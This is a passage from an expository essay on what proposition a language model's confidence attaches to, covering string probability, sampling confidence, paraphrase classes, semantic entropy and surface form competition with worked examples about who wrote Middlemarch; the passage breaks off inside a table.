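# What Proposition a Language Model's Confidence Attaches To

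## Credences, propositions and the ways of measuring a model's confidence

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Researchers often describe these models as having beliefs, saying for example that a model is "80% confident" that a claim is true. The number may come from the probabilities the network computes over words, from how much its answers vary when someone repeats a question, or from a percentage the model writes when asked. People use it to decide when to trust an answer and to tell a mistake from a lie. For either purpose, the number has to be a degree of confidence in some proposition, and that proposition is harder to identify than it seems.

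Suppose someone asks a model 100 times who wrote the novel *Middlemarch*. It answers "George Eliot" 45 times, "It was George Eliot" 15 times, "Mary Ann Evans" (George Eliot's real name) 20 times and "Charlotte Brontë" 20 times. The model's confidence in the exact string "George Eliot" is 0.45. The figure rises to 0.60 if we include the answers that put the same name in a sentence, and to 0.80 if we include every answer that refers to the same person. The model's confidence that a woman wrote the book is 1.00, because even the wrong answers name a woman. These figures differ only in what counts as the same answer, and asking the model another thousand times would not settle that.

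### What a credence is a credence in

Philosophers call what a person believes a *proposition*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains propositions as whatever sentences express. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition because they mean the same thing. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences are usually interpreted in terms of betting. If someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, she should pay up to $0.75 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is open and nothing if it is closed, so her credence that it is open is 0.75.

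A betting ticket must state the condition under which it pays. A ticket that pays if George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* is different from one that pays if a woman wrote it. A ticket on George Eliot and a ticket on Mary Ann Evans pay in exactly the same circumstances, but a buyer who doesn't know that George Eliot was Evans's pen name may offer very different prices for them. Whether she has two credences or one depends on the rule of *individuation*, which determines when two sentences express the same proposition.

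Language models may not have credences at all. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mostly mean it literally, as a claim about internal states that help explain what the model does. They think it plausible that such states exist but find the evidence inconclusive. The problem of individuation arises whether or not models have credences, since even someone who treats them as a convenient fiction has to say which proposition each credence is about.

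Rules of individuation differ in *grain*, or how finely they tell propositions apart. At the finest grain, the object of confidence is a *string*, an exact sequence of words or tokens. "George Eliot" and "It was George Eliot" are then two objects, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15. This sounds much too fine for human belief, although one respected theory comes close. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to have a sentence in an inner "language of thought" stored and ready for use. Those sentences are not in English, so the similarity is partial. The appeal of strings is more direct for language models, because they assign probabilities to strings and nobody has to judge which strings mean the same thing.

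A coarser rule groups strings into *paraphrase classes*, sets of strings that say the same thing, and takes the class as the object of the model's confidence. The two answers containing "George Eliot" merge, which gives 0.60. It is harder to say whether "Mary Ann Evans" belongs with them. The German logician Gottlob Frege observed in 1892 that a person can accept a claim about something under one name and reject it under another. A reader who doesn't know that both names refer to the same person can rationally accept that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* and deny that Mary Ann Evans did. Frege reasoned that if such a state of mind is coherent, the two sentences cannot express the same thought. By this reasoning, the 20 Evans answers stay outside the class.

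Contents closed under entailment are coarser still. Robert Stalnaker, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds (complete ways that things might have been) in which the belief is true, however it is worded. If a name stands for the same person in every possible world, as most philosophers now hold, the Eliot and Evans answers share one content, and the figure for it is 0.80. If *q* is true in every world in which *p* is true, a coherent credence in *q* is at least as high as the credence in *p*. Given that Eliot and Brontë were women, all 100 answers imply that a woman wrote the book, so the figure for that proposition is 1.00. A reader who takes "George" to be a man's name and doesn't know that Eliot was a woman will accept the name but reject the consequence. The view suits much ordinary talk, since someone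 who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, and hardly needs a separate record of each. Mathematics is a notorious problem for the view, because "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" are both true in every possible world, so anyone who believes one would thereby believe the other.

### From tokens to strings

The raw material of most confidence figures is a set of probabilities over *tokens*, the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks that make up a model's vocabulary. Given some text, the network maps each token to a list of numbers, refines these lists through a stack of layers in the light of the surrounding tokens, and ends with one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, the logits, can be positive or negative. A formula called softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to 1:

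$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the score of token $k$, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that the user chooses. A low temperature piles the probability onto the leading tokens and a high one spreads it out. To produce text, a program draws a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. The probability of a whole string $w_1 \dots w_n$ after a question $x$ is therefore a product, one factor per token:

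$$p(w_1 \dots w_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid x, w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

Every quantity in these two formulas concerns which token comes next, and none is, on its face, a probability that someone wrote a novel.

### The confidence estimators

A *confidence estimator* is any procedure that reads a number off a model and offers it as the model's confidence. There are a great many. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 of them, 16 of which need access to the network's internals and so cannot serve for closed models. Four basic types account for most of the variety. (Truth probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, make a further type.)

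| Estimator | Input | What the number is literally about |
|---|---|---|
| String probability | A question and one exact answer | This sequence of tokens coming next |
| Sampling confidence | A question, many answers to it, and a rule for sorting them | The next answer falling into a given class |
| Yes-no probability | A claim, or a question with a proposed answer, and a request for a verdict | The word "true" or "yes" coming next, as a verdict on the claim |
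| Stated confidence | A question, usually an answer, and a request for a number | Whatever the request names, usually "this answer is correct" |

String probability, the product in the second formula, tends to shrink as the string gets longer. In Keeling and Street's example, 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each give a string probability of about 0.000014. A model could hardly doubt every long statement that much. Researchers therefore often use some average over the tokens; *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists length-normalised likelihood and inverse perplexity among the measures used. The geometric mean in Keeling and Street's example is 0.8, which looks more sensible but is not the probability of the string or of anything else.

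Sampling confidence is the share of repeated answers that fall into the same class. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, draw 16 answers to each question, have a language model sort them by meaning, and count the answers in each class. The sorting rule is a *collapsing function*, which puts answers into classes so that the probabilities within a class can be added. Semantic entropy, a well-known measure of uncertainty, also uses this kind of sorting. The measured confidence depends on the grain of the classes. For the *Middlemarch* answers, a judge that uses Eliot's biography will return 0.80, and one that sorts by wording will return 0.60. It is also not always clear that an answer belongs in any class. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask where a string such as "probably heads" should go when the classes are "heads"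 and "tails".

To get a yes-no probability, Matta and colleagues show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Keeling and Street doubt that any such calculation yields a credence. Counting only "Yes" ignores synonyms like "sure" and "absolutely". Adding the synonyms still leaves some probability on stray words like "Basingstoke", so yes and no don't sum to 1. Dividing by the total for yes and no removes the stray words, but it also removes "probably" and "unsure", which express legitimate attitudes to the claim. How much this last objection matters surely varies from prompt to prompt, since the division removes little when a model puts nearly all its probability on the two words requested.

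A small change in the question can also change which claim the model is judging. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) compares the usual question, whether the answer is correct, with the question of whether the information so far is enough to show that this answer is the only correct one. In a guessing game whose only clue is "a Victorian novelist", the guess "George Eliot" may well be right, but the clue also fits other novelists. Both questions can be answered with a probability of "yes", and the two probabilities should differ.

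Stated confidence looks like the most straightforward measure because the request specifies what the number is for. Matta and colleagues write "Provide the probability that your guess is correct", and *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model its own full response and asks how confident it is "that the proposed answer is correct". But a credence that an answer is correct also depends on what the grader will accept, and therefore on the grain at which the grader distinguishes answers. A model that has just answered "Mary Ann Evans" might be certain that Evans wrote *Middlemarch* and still doubt that its answer would be marked correct if the answer key lists "George Eliot".

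"The answer is X" and "my answer is correct" differ most when a question has several right answers. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 answers, 6 name acetaminophen, 12 name ibuprofen and 2 are wrong. The sampling confidence of acetaminophen is therefore 0.3, although 90% of the answers are right. They then built 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its average sampling confidence fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. The yes-no probability that the answer was correct was too high throughout, but it moved much less, from 79.2% to 75.4%. Having more ways to be right is a reason for lower confidence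 in any particular answer, but not for lower confidence that the answer given is correct.

### The assumption that frequency equals credence

To get from a count of answers to a belief takes a premise, and most work on sampling leaves it unspoken. Matta and colleagues write it down. Let $c(x, y)$ be the model's credence that answer class $y$ is the correct answer to question $x$, and let $g(x, y)$ be the probability that a sampled answer falls into class $y$. They call the premise "sampling faithfulness":

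$$g(x, y) = c(x, y) \quad \text{for every question } x \text{ and class } y$$

The left side is the randomness of the program that draws the tokens, which would exist even if the model had no credences, while the right side is uncertainty about the world.

One reason to ask for an argument that an answer's frequency measures the model's credence is that the frequency changes with the sampling temperature, which the user sets. Suppose that each of the four *Middlemarch* answers were a single token, and that the original tally came from sampling at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The probability of "George Eliot" rises from 0.45 to 0.66, and the combined probability of the answers naming her rises from 0.80 to 0.87. Near temperature 0, the model would give the most common answer every time. None of this changes the model's weights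 or, presumably, any beliefs they encode. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at the temperature used in training, typically 1, without excluding any tokens. Matta and colleagues, who state their premise for whatever temperature the experimenter uses, sampled at 0.5. Keeling and Street add that even at the training temperature, nobody has described a mechanism that would make the frequency of an answer track a credence.

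Wagner and Abend go further and argue that how often a good answerer gives an answer should differ from her credence in it. Suppose she has to call the toss of a coin that she knows lands heads 70% of the time. She will be right 70% of the time if she always calls heads, but only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) if she calls heads in 70% of cases to match her credence. Anyone answering for accuracy should therefore always give the best guess, which makes a credence of 0.7 look exactly like certainty from the outside. Varied answers can just as easily suggest doubt where there is none. A model that has only been through the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate text, may alternate between "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans" simply because books do. Later training rewards good answers but usually penalises drifting too far from the imitative model, so a finished system's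 answer frequencies probably reflect both influences, in unknown proportions.

The frequencies can still carry information about a credence without being equal to it, and there is evidence that different estimators respond to something in common. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) measured belief by both token probabilities and sampling, over 72 combinations of model family, training stage, method and kind of entity, and the two measures correlated at 0.974. But the token probabilities overstated the level of belief in fictional entities, so a high correlation is not enough to support a claim about level, such as "80% confident". When sampled answers break the rules of probability, as Matta and colleagues point out, either the model's credences are incoherent or its frequencies are not its credences, and the frequencies alone cannot show which.

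A model's credence can be inferred from many of its outputs instead of being identified with any one of them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 prompts about each of 1,500 cases, 500 in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For each case, they inferred the single hidden number that best accounted for the model's responses. In the most capable models, that number predicted unseen responses well, and a single stated probability recovered over 90% of its predictive performance. In weaker models, the stated probability did markedly worse. This is the best support so far for measuring credence by simply asking for a probability, at least with strong models. But a stated probability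 is itself a sampled output, and in the two models tested for this, about half the variation in the probability stated for a given case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write first. The method also takes the proposition as given, because the experimenters chose the event in advance, such as a particular player being the werewolf, and all 16 prompts concerned that event.

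## The view that confidence attaches to strings

On the most literal reading of the formulas for token and string probabilities, a model's confidence is always confidence that a certain sequence of tokens will follow a certain text. The main argument for this view is based on how models acquire their probabilities.

### What training fits

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program feeds text to the network and checks what probability the network gave to each token that actually came next. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty:

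$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\left(x_t^{(i)} \mid x_{<t}^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t^{(i)}$ is the token at position $t$ in the $i$-th of $N$ passages, and $x_{<t}^{(i)}$ is the text before it. A token to which the network gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. Suppose that 70% of the passages beginning "The author of *Middlemarch* is" continue with "George" and 30% with "Mary". The average penalty for this token is lowest, at 0.61, when the network gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would raise it to 0.76. A well-trained network will therefore give "George" a probability of 0.7 even if nothing in its weights amounts to doubt about who wrote the book.

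Statisticians use the same logarithmic penalty to score human forecasters, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her real probabilities. The outputs of a pretrained network can therefore fairly be called forecasts, but they are forecasts of text. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that training calibrates the network on the event "this token comes next", and that a network could be perfectly calibrated on such events while giving a high probability to a popular falsehood. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

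The probability of a string also depends on how likely someone is to want to express its message. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats the string's probability as the product of that likelihood and the probability that the person would word the message this way. A good model of English should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", regardless of who went, because few people are called Cordelia.

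The case for strings is weaker for the models that people actually use, which go through further training on rewards. In the ideal case, which Aboulalaâ also sets out, this training turns the original probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward for giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training penalises drifting from the original model. Suppose that raters prefer the familiar name, so that $r/\beta$ is higher by 2 for "George Eliot" than for "Mary Ann Evans". Starting from 0.7 and 0.3, the probability of "George Eliot" rises to 0.95. This is no longer an estimate of how often anything occurs in a body of text. It is still a fact about what the model will write, but a loaded die also has a definite probability of landing on six, and nobody would call the die confident.

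The same stage of training also gives the first good reason to look for beliefs about the world. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a merely pretrained network has no beliefs, because a belief is defective if it is false, while the network's internal states are defective only if they predict text badly. Training that rewards truthful answers can give those states a new standard to meet, and they might then become beliefs. If that is right, the string view is most secure for models that have only been pretrained.

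### Sentences as objects of belief

Some philosophers treated sentences as the objects of belief long before language models existed. Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1947 that to believe that snow is white is, roughly, to be disposed to assent to some sentence with the same structure as "snow is white" and matching meanings in each part. Jerry Fodor held instead that the sentences belong to an inner language of thought. In 1978, Hartry Field divided belief into two relations, one between the believer and an inner sentence and the other between that sentence and what it means.

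These theories deal easily with the reader who accepts that Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* but denies that Evans did. Her state of mind is puzzling because whatever is true of a thing should be true of it under any name. As Taylor (1998), in *Propositional attitude statements*, explains, many philosophers concluded that a report of someone's belief does not simply attribute a property to the person named in it. Sentential theories can explain why. "George Eliot" has eleven letters and "Mary Ann Evans" has twelve, and nobody finds that paradoxical, because the subject is the names. If belief is a relation to a sentence, then a reader can stand in it to one sentence and not to the other. Mathematics causes no trouble either, since "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" are different sentences. (Carnap's version does less well with names. If both names stand for the same person in every possible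 world, his matching rule puts the two sentences together again.)

The best-known objection concerns translation. Felappi (2015) notes that Alonzo Church presented it mainly against Carnap but meant it for every theory of this kind. If "Pia believes that snow is white" is about the English sentence "snow is white", then a faithful German translation must keep that English sentence in quotation marks. A German reader who knows no English would not learn from it what Pia believes, although he would learn this from the ordinary translation. This consequence is much easier to accept for a language model's probabilities, because the probability that a model gives to an English sentence is a fact about English, and the German sentence has its own probability.

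The precedent supports only half of the string view. It shows that objects as finely distinguished as sentences can be useful in a theory of belief. But in all these theories the believer assents to the sentence or stores it as a belief, and none of them identifies belief with expecting the sentence to appear. A child can be certain that a fairy tale will end with "they lived happily ever after" without believing that anyone did.

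### Surface form competition

On multiple-choice tests, how strongly a model expects an answer's words can differ from how strongly it believes the answer. Researchers often score these tests by computing the probability of each listed option as a continuation of the question and counting the most probable one as the model's answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) reports that GPT-3, asked for the most populous nation in North America, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When "USA" was replaced with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability. The paper attributes this to *surface form competition*, in which different wordings of one answer have to share a fixed total of probability, so a rare wording of the right answer can score below a common wording of a wrong one.

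Some invented figures show how this works. For simplicity, each answer ends after the tokens shown.

| Answer | Token probabilities | String probability | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.51 × 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| USA | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| U.S. of A. | 0.10 × 0.11 × 0.95 × 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Canada | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| United Mexican States | 0.51 × 0.002 × 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

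The first three answers name the right country and have a combined probability of 0.75. But a test that offers only "U.S. of A." and "Canada" will record the answer "Canada", by a margin of five to one, because most of the right answer's probability is on wordings that the test doesn't list. Length also lowers the probability of "U.S. of A.": even its last two tokens, which are nearly certain given the first two, reduce it by another 9%.

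The geometric mean, which *LUMOS* (2026) uses to measure how strongly a model favours an answer, offsets that penalty. In the table, it ranks "U.S. of A." above "Canada", as it should, but also above "USA", which the model is 24 times as likely to write. It also ranks "United Mexican States" above "Canada".

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a different correction, which divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt such as "the answer is:". If "U.S. of A." has a probability of 0.00001 after the neutral prompt and "Canada" has 0.001, their scores are 1,000 and 50, so the right answer ranks first. With the largest version of GPT-3, this method did best or tied for best on 62.5% of the datasets. The scores can rank answers, but they aren't degrees of belief, which can't exceed 1.

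How much competition matters depends a good deal on the prompt. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) worked out when it could change a model's choice. If a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if they all meant "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be 0.45, and the model would still choose "whirlpool bath". When the researchers listed the options in the prompt and added two solved examples, competition could have changed the instruction-tuned models' choice in at most 5% of cases.

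The problem persists in the many tests of pretrained models that don't list the options. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one small model on English text and another on the same text after machine translation into Spanish and back. On a test of school science, the first scored 72.3% and the second 70.0%. When the researchers scored each option by the most probable of up to six wordings, the models scored 70.4% and 70.3%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, the first model's 4.4-point lead became a 1.3-point lead for the second, so the correction is not exact. If the round trip through Spanish had lost some facts as well as some phrasings, the first model should have stayed ahead.

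A defender of the string view can accept all of these results. The model in the table does give "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.", but this is a mistake only to someone who wanted to know about countries. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that there is no theoretical reason to expect paraphrases to have similar probabilities, since they seldom carry exactly the same information. However, the view awkwardly implies that the two models of Janeiro and colleagues differ in what they are confident of, when they most likely learned the same facts in different words.

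### Credence as assent to a sentence

Hofweber and colleagues avoid the competition between answers by asking the model to assent to a claim, much as Carnap's theory would suggest. Let $as(p)$ be the total probability of all replies that express assent to the question "Is it the case that *p*?", such as "yes", "yeah" and "I couldn't agree more", and let $ds(p)$ be the total for replies that express dissent. The model's credence in *p* is then

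$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

This definition extends the yes-no probability to other ways of agreeing and disagreeing, and the division excludes refusals to answer. Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that *p*", which comment on the model's own state of mind as well as on the claim. In practice, they suggest counting only "yes" and "no". They restrict the definition to what they call revealed belief, because a model that had learned to lie would agree with claims it did not believe.

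Suppose that when a model is asked "Is it the case that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*?", it assigns a probability of 0.80 to assent, 0.10 to dissent and 0.10 to everything else. Its credence is 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89. If it assigns 0.72 to assent and 0.18 to dissent when asked "Is it the case that *Middlemarch* was written by George Eliot?", its credence is 0.80. The formula gives two credences for what seems to be one proposition. Its left side mentions a proposition, but on the right side *p* is a string of words inside a prompt, and nothing in the definition ensures that different strings yield the same credence.

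Hofweber and colleagues clearly intend credences to attach to propositions, since they object to raw token probabilities precisely because those attach to tokens. They discuss a similar mismatch with negation, where a model's assent to "not *p*" may differ from its dissent from *p*, and they treat it as a failure of rationality in the model, not a flaw in the definition. That reply doesn't work when rewording a claim changes the model's confidence. A function can assign badly matched values to a claim and its negation because they are two propositions, but it can't assign two values to the same proposition. Choosing one official wording would restore a single value, though Keeling and Street object that any such choice is arbitrary. Averaging over wordings would also work, but it requires first deciding which wordings express the same proposition.

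The definition works unchanged if *p* is a sentence. The figures 0.89 and 0.80 are then credences in two sentences, and anyone who thinks synonymous sentences deserve equal credence can criticise the model for the difference. Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of coherence apply to models trained for truthfulness, so they could add equal credence for synonymous sentences to those norms. On this reading, their proposal is a version of the string view. It is better than string probability because it measures assent to a sentence instead of the chance that the sentence will appear.

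### Whether talk of credence is shorthand

Researchers who say that a model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* do not seem to be talking about strings. Keeling and Street reject the possible reply that such statements are shorthand for facts about tokens. They argue that this reply would be plausible if researchers credited models with confidence only in claims of the form "token *t* follows sequence *s*", but researchers also credit them with confidence in claims about film directors and much else.

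Keeling and Street also argue against a looser kind of shorthand, on which the 75% is simply a useful signal that engineers have learned to extract, like the reading on a gauge. They point to the reasons researchers give for their work. Many researchers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and warn that a model could produce well-calibrated numbers just by imitating a well-calibrated person. The warning makes sense only if a model could have some confidence of its own that the numbers might not reflect. Keeling and Street allow that a few researchers may speak less literally, but their argument is convincing as an account of what most researchers mean.

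Researchers who ascribe credences to models mean it literally, but they could still be wrong, as chemists were when they said that burning wood releases phlogiston. Keeling and Street accept that if models have no credences, then every statement that ascribes one is false. So a defender of the string view can drop the claim that these statements are shorthand and say that researchers are sincerely mistaken.

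This reply has to explain why the mistake is so useful. The single number that Smolin and Wilder inferred for each event predicted the most capable models' responses to quite different prompts. If a model had only separate probabilities for separate strings, there would be no obvious reason for one number per event to predict these responses. A defender could answer that training on human text, in which people's statements and choices are usually consistent, would produce the same pattern even if the model had no credence in the event. That is possible, but the explanation is so far only a sketch, whereas the hypothesis that the model has a credence in the event predicts the pattern directly.

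## The view that confidence attaches to classes of paraphrases

The natural way to repair the string view is to ignore differences in wording. On this view, a model's confidence that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* is the total probability of all the answers that say so, in whatever words. The probabilities of "U.S. of A." and "USA" are then added together, and two models that learned the same facts from differently worded texts can be equally confident of them. Matta and colleagues adopt this view by defining their credence function over classes of answers. They also assume that all correct answers to a question belong to one class. That assumption fails for a request for a headache drug, because ibuprofen and acetaminophen are both correct but are not paraphrases of each other.

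### The collapsing function

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write the collapsing function, the rule that sorts answers into classes, as $B$. It takes a question $x$ and an answer string $z$ and returns one of $K$ numbered classes. The probability of class $k$ is then

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The probabilities of the strings in a class can be added because a model gives exactly one string at a time and $B$ puts each string in exactly one class. No string is counted twice, and the probabilities of the classes add up to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues take the probability of the most likely class as the model's confidence in its answer. To sort the answers, they use a second language model to reduce each one to a short standard form, so that "It was George Eliot" becomes "George Eliot".

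Nakkiran and colleagues allow $B$ to be any function, not just one that sorts answers by meaning, and they define calibration separately for each choice of $B$. A function that sorted the *Middlemarch* answers by word count would put "George Eliot" and "Charlotte Brontë" in one class with a probability of 0.65, and the arithmetic would still be sound. Defenders of the paraphrase view therefore need a reason to prefer sorting by meaning to all the other ways of sorting.

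### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the best-known measure that sorts answers by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* to predict when a model's answer is likely to be wrong. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of outcomes. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability, and it rises as there are more outcomes and their probabilities become more equal.

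The procedure starts by sampling several answers to a question, often ten. A small language model trained to recognise entailment then compares the answers in pairs. It reads the question together with each of the two answers and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and then it does the same in the other direction. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers within each group $c$ and computes

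$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

If the model's provider does not reveal probabilities, each group's share of the sampled answers can be used instead. The results below are for the 100 *Middlemarch* answers and use natural logarithms.

| Rule for sorting | Class probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Same string | 0.45, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.29 |
| Same name | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.95 |
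| Same person | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Same sex of author | 1.00 | 0 |

The first row is ordinary entropy over strings. Either the second or the third row could be called the semantic entropy. The procedure returns the third if the entailment model classifies "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans" as entailing each other, and the second if it doesn't. Grouping strings by name lowers the entropy by 0.34, and grouping names by person lowers it by another 0.45, so in this example the choice between two ideas of sameness matters more than the initial decision to ignore wording.

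Kuhn and colleagues judged the measure by how well it separates wrong answers from right ones, using the usual score, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the measure gives a higher uncertainty score to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong than to one it got right, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.80 for a string entropy adjusted for length. The model's ten answers to a question had 3.9 different meanings on average when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. The AUROC depends only on how the questions are ranked, so halving every uncertainty score would leave it unchanged. A high AUROC, like a high correlation, therefore cannot support a claim about the level of uncertainty.

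Semantic entropy is still a standard baseline, but it is no longer among the best measures of uncertainty. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) ranked eleven measures by how well they detected mistakes by five models with up to 12 billion parameters. Allowing for statistical error, semantic entropy ranked between seventh and last. Entropy over strings, which treats every new wording as a new answer, ranked third or fourth.

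Small samples are part of the problem. Ten answers will miss a meaning with a probability of 0.05 about 60% of the time, so the measured entropy tends to be too low. But small samples miss strings as well as meanings, so they can hardly explain why the string measure did better. It may matter more that the top three measures all use graded scores for how strongly the answers entail one another, instead of relying only on sharp groups. This is a problem for the paraphrase view because graded scores can measure how unsure a model is about a question, but without classes there are no sets of paraphrases whose probabilities can be added to give the model's confidence in any one answer.

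### What the comparison step measures

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, trace the weakness to how these measures compare answers. Every such measure compares answers in pairs, then summarises the comparisons in one number. Researchers had worked mostly on the summary and had borrowed the comparison method from tools built for other purposes.

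Hoche and colleagues tested two of those tools on pairs of answers whose relation they already knew. For 1,000 questions, they took the shortest and longest of a model's correct answers, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence adding that Darwin published *The Origin of Species* in 1859. An entailment model gave these pairs a mean similarity of only 0.29. They also took 1,000 correct answers and had a language model replace the key fact in each with a plausible falsehood, such as Alfred Wallace for Darwin. A general sentence encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers for comparison, gave the contradictory pairs a mean similarity of 0.91.

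The score of 0.91 is clearly a failure, since the encoder responded to the shared topic and phrasing and hardly to the fact in question. The score of 0.29 is easier to defend. The short answer does not entail the long one, because Darwin could have written the book without publishing it in 1859. The two answers differ in meaning, but they answer the question in the same way. If they belong in one class, as Hoche and colleagues believe, the paraphrase view has to define its classes by sameness of answer instead of sameness of meaning.

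Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder to recognise when two responses give the same answer. They sampled ten answers to each of several thousand questions and had a language model mark each one against an answer key. They treated two correct answers to a question as the same, and a correct and an incorrect one as different. The trained encoder gave the short and long answers a mean similarity of 0.80 and the contradictory ones 0.45.

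They put this encoder into seven existing measures and changed nothing else. They tested each measure with six models on three sets of questions, and the new encoder improved the result in 120 of the 126 cases. The best mean AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.76, and that of semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73. Before the change, semantic entropy did worse than a simple average of the uncertainty at each token of a single answer, which scored 0.64. This is strong evidence that the old ways of comparing answers made the measures perform worse, which probably helps to explain the poor ranking that McCabe and colleagues found.

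### Sameness relative to a question

Whether two answers mean the same thing depends on the question. Kuhn and colleagues point out that "Paris" by itself is not a statement and so entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris." They therefore give their entailment model the question along with the answers.

The question completes fragmentary answers and also helps determine which answers are equivalent. "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans" are the same answer to the question of who wrote *Middlemarch*, but different answers to the question of which name appeared on the title page. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by defining two answers as equivalent with respect to a question if, in every situation compatible with the question, each is true whenever the other is. A collapsing function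 also takes the question as an input, so the formalism can already represent this dependence. Because of the dependence, though, no single list of synonyms could determine the classes for every question.

In practice, leaving out the question seems to make little difference. When Hoche and colleagues retrained their encoder on answers without the questions, its mean AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.742. McCabe and colleagues found that an entailment model given only the answers matched a person's sorting about as well as a language model that was also given the question. Trivia questions rarely depend on the difference between a person and a pen name, so these tests may understate how much the question matters elsewhere.

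### Building groups from pairs

Sorting answers into separate classes requires an equivalence relation, which must be reflexive, symmetric and transitive. The difficulty is with transitivity, which requires that if answer A is equivalent to answer B and B is equivalent to answer C, then A is equivalent to C. Mutual entailment is transitive in logic, but an entailment model's judgments can violate transitivity because the model makes mistakes and sometimes accepts pairs that are only nearly equivalent.

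Suppose 10 of the 45 "George Eliot" answers had instead read "George Eliot (Mary Ann Evans)". A judge might reasonably match this double answer with either name alone but not match the two names with each other. These judgments don't define classes, because the double answer would have to share a class with each name, which would put both names in the same class.

The procedure that Kuhn and colleagues use will return classes anyway. It is greedy, which means that it deals with the answers one at a time and never revises a decision. It compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group, adds it to a group that matches, and otherwise starts a new group. The result then depends on which of the three kinds of answer naming Eliot or Evans happens to come first:

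| First to arrive | Resulting classes | Confidence in the largest class |
|---|---|---|
| "George Eliot" | Eliot and double answers; Evans; Brontë | 0.60 |
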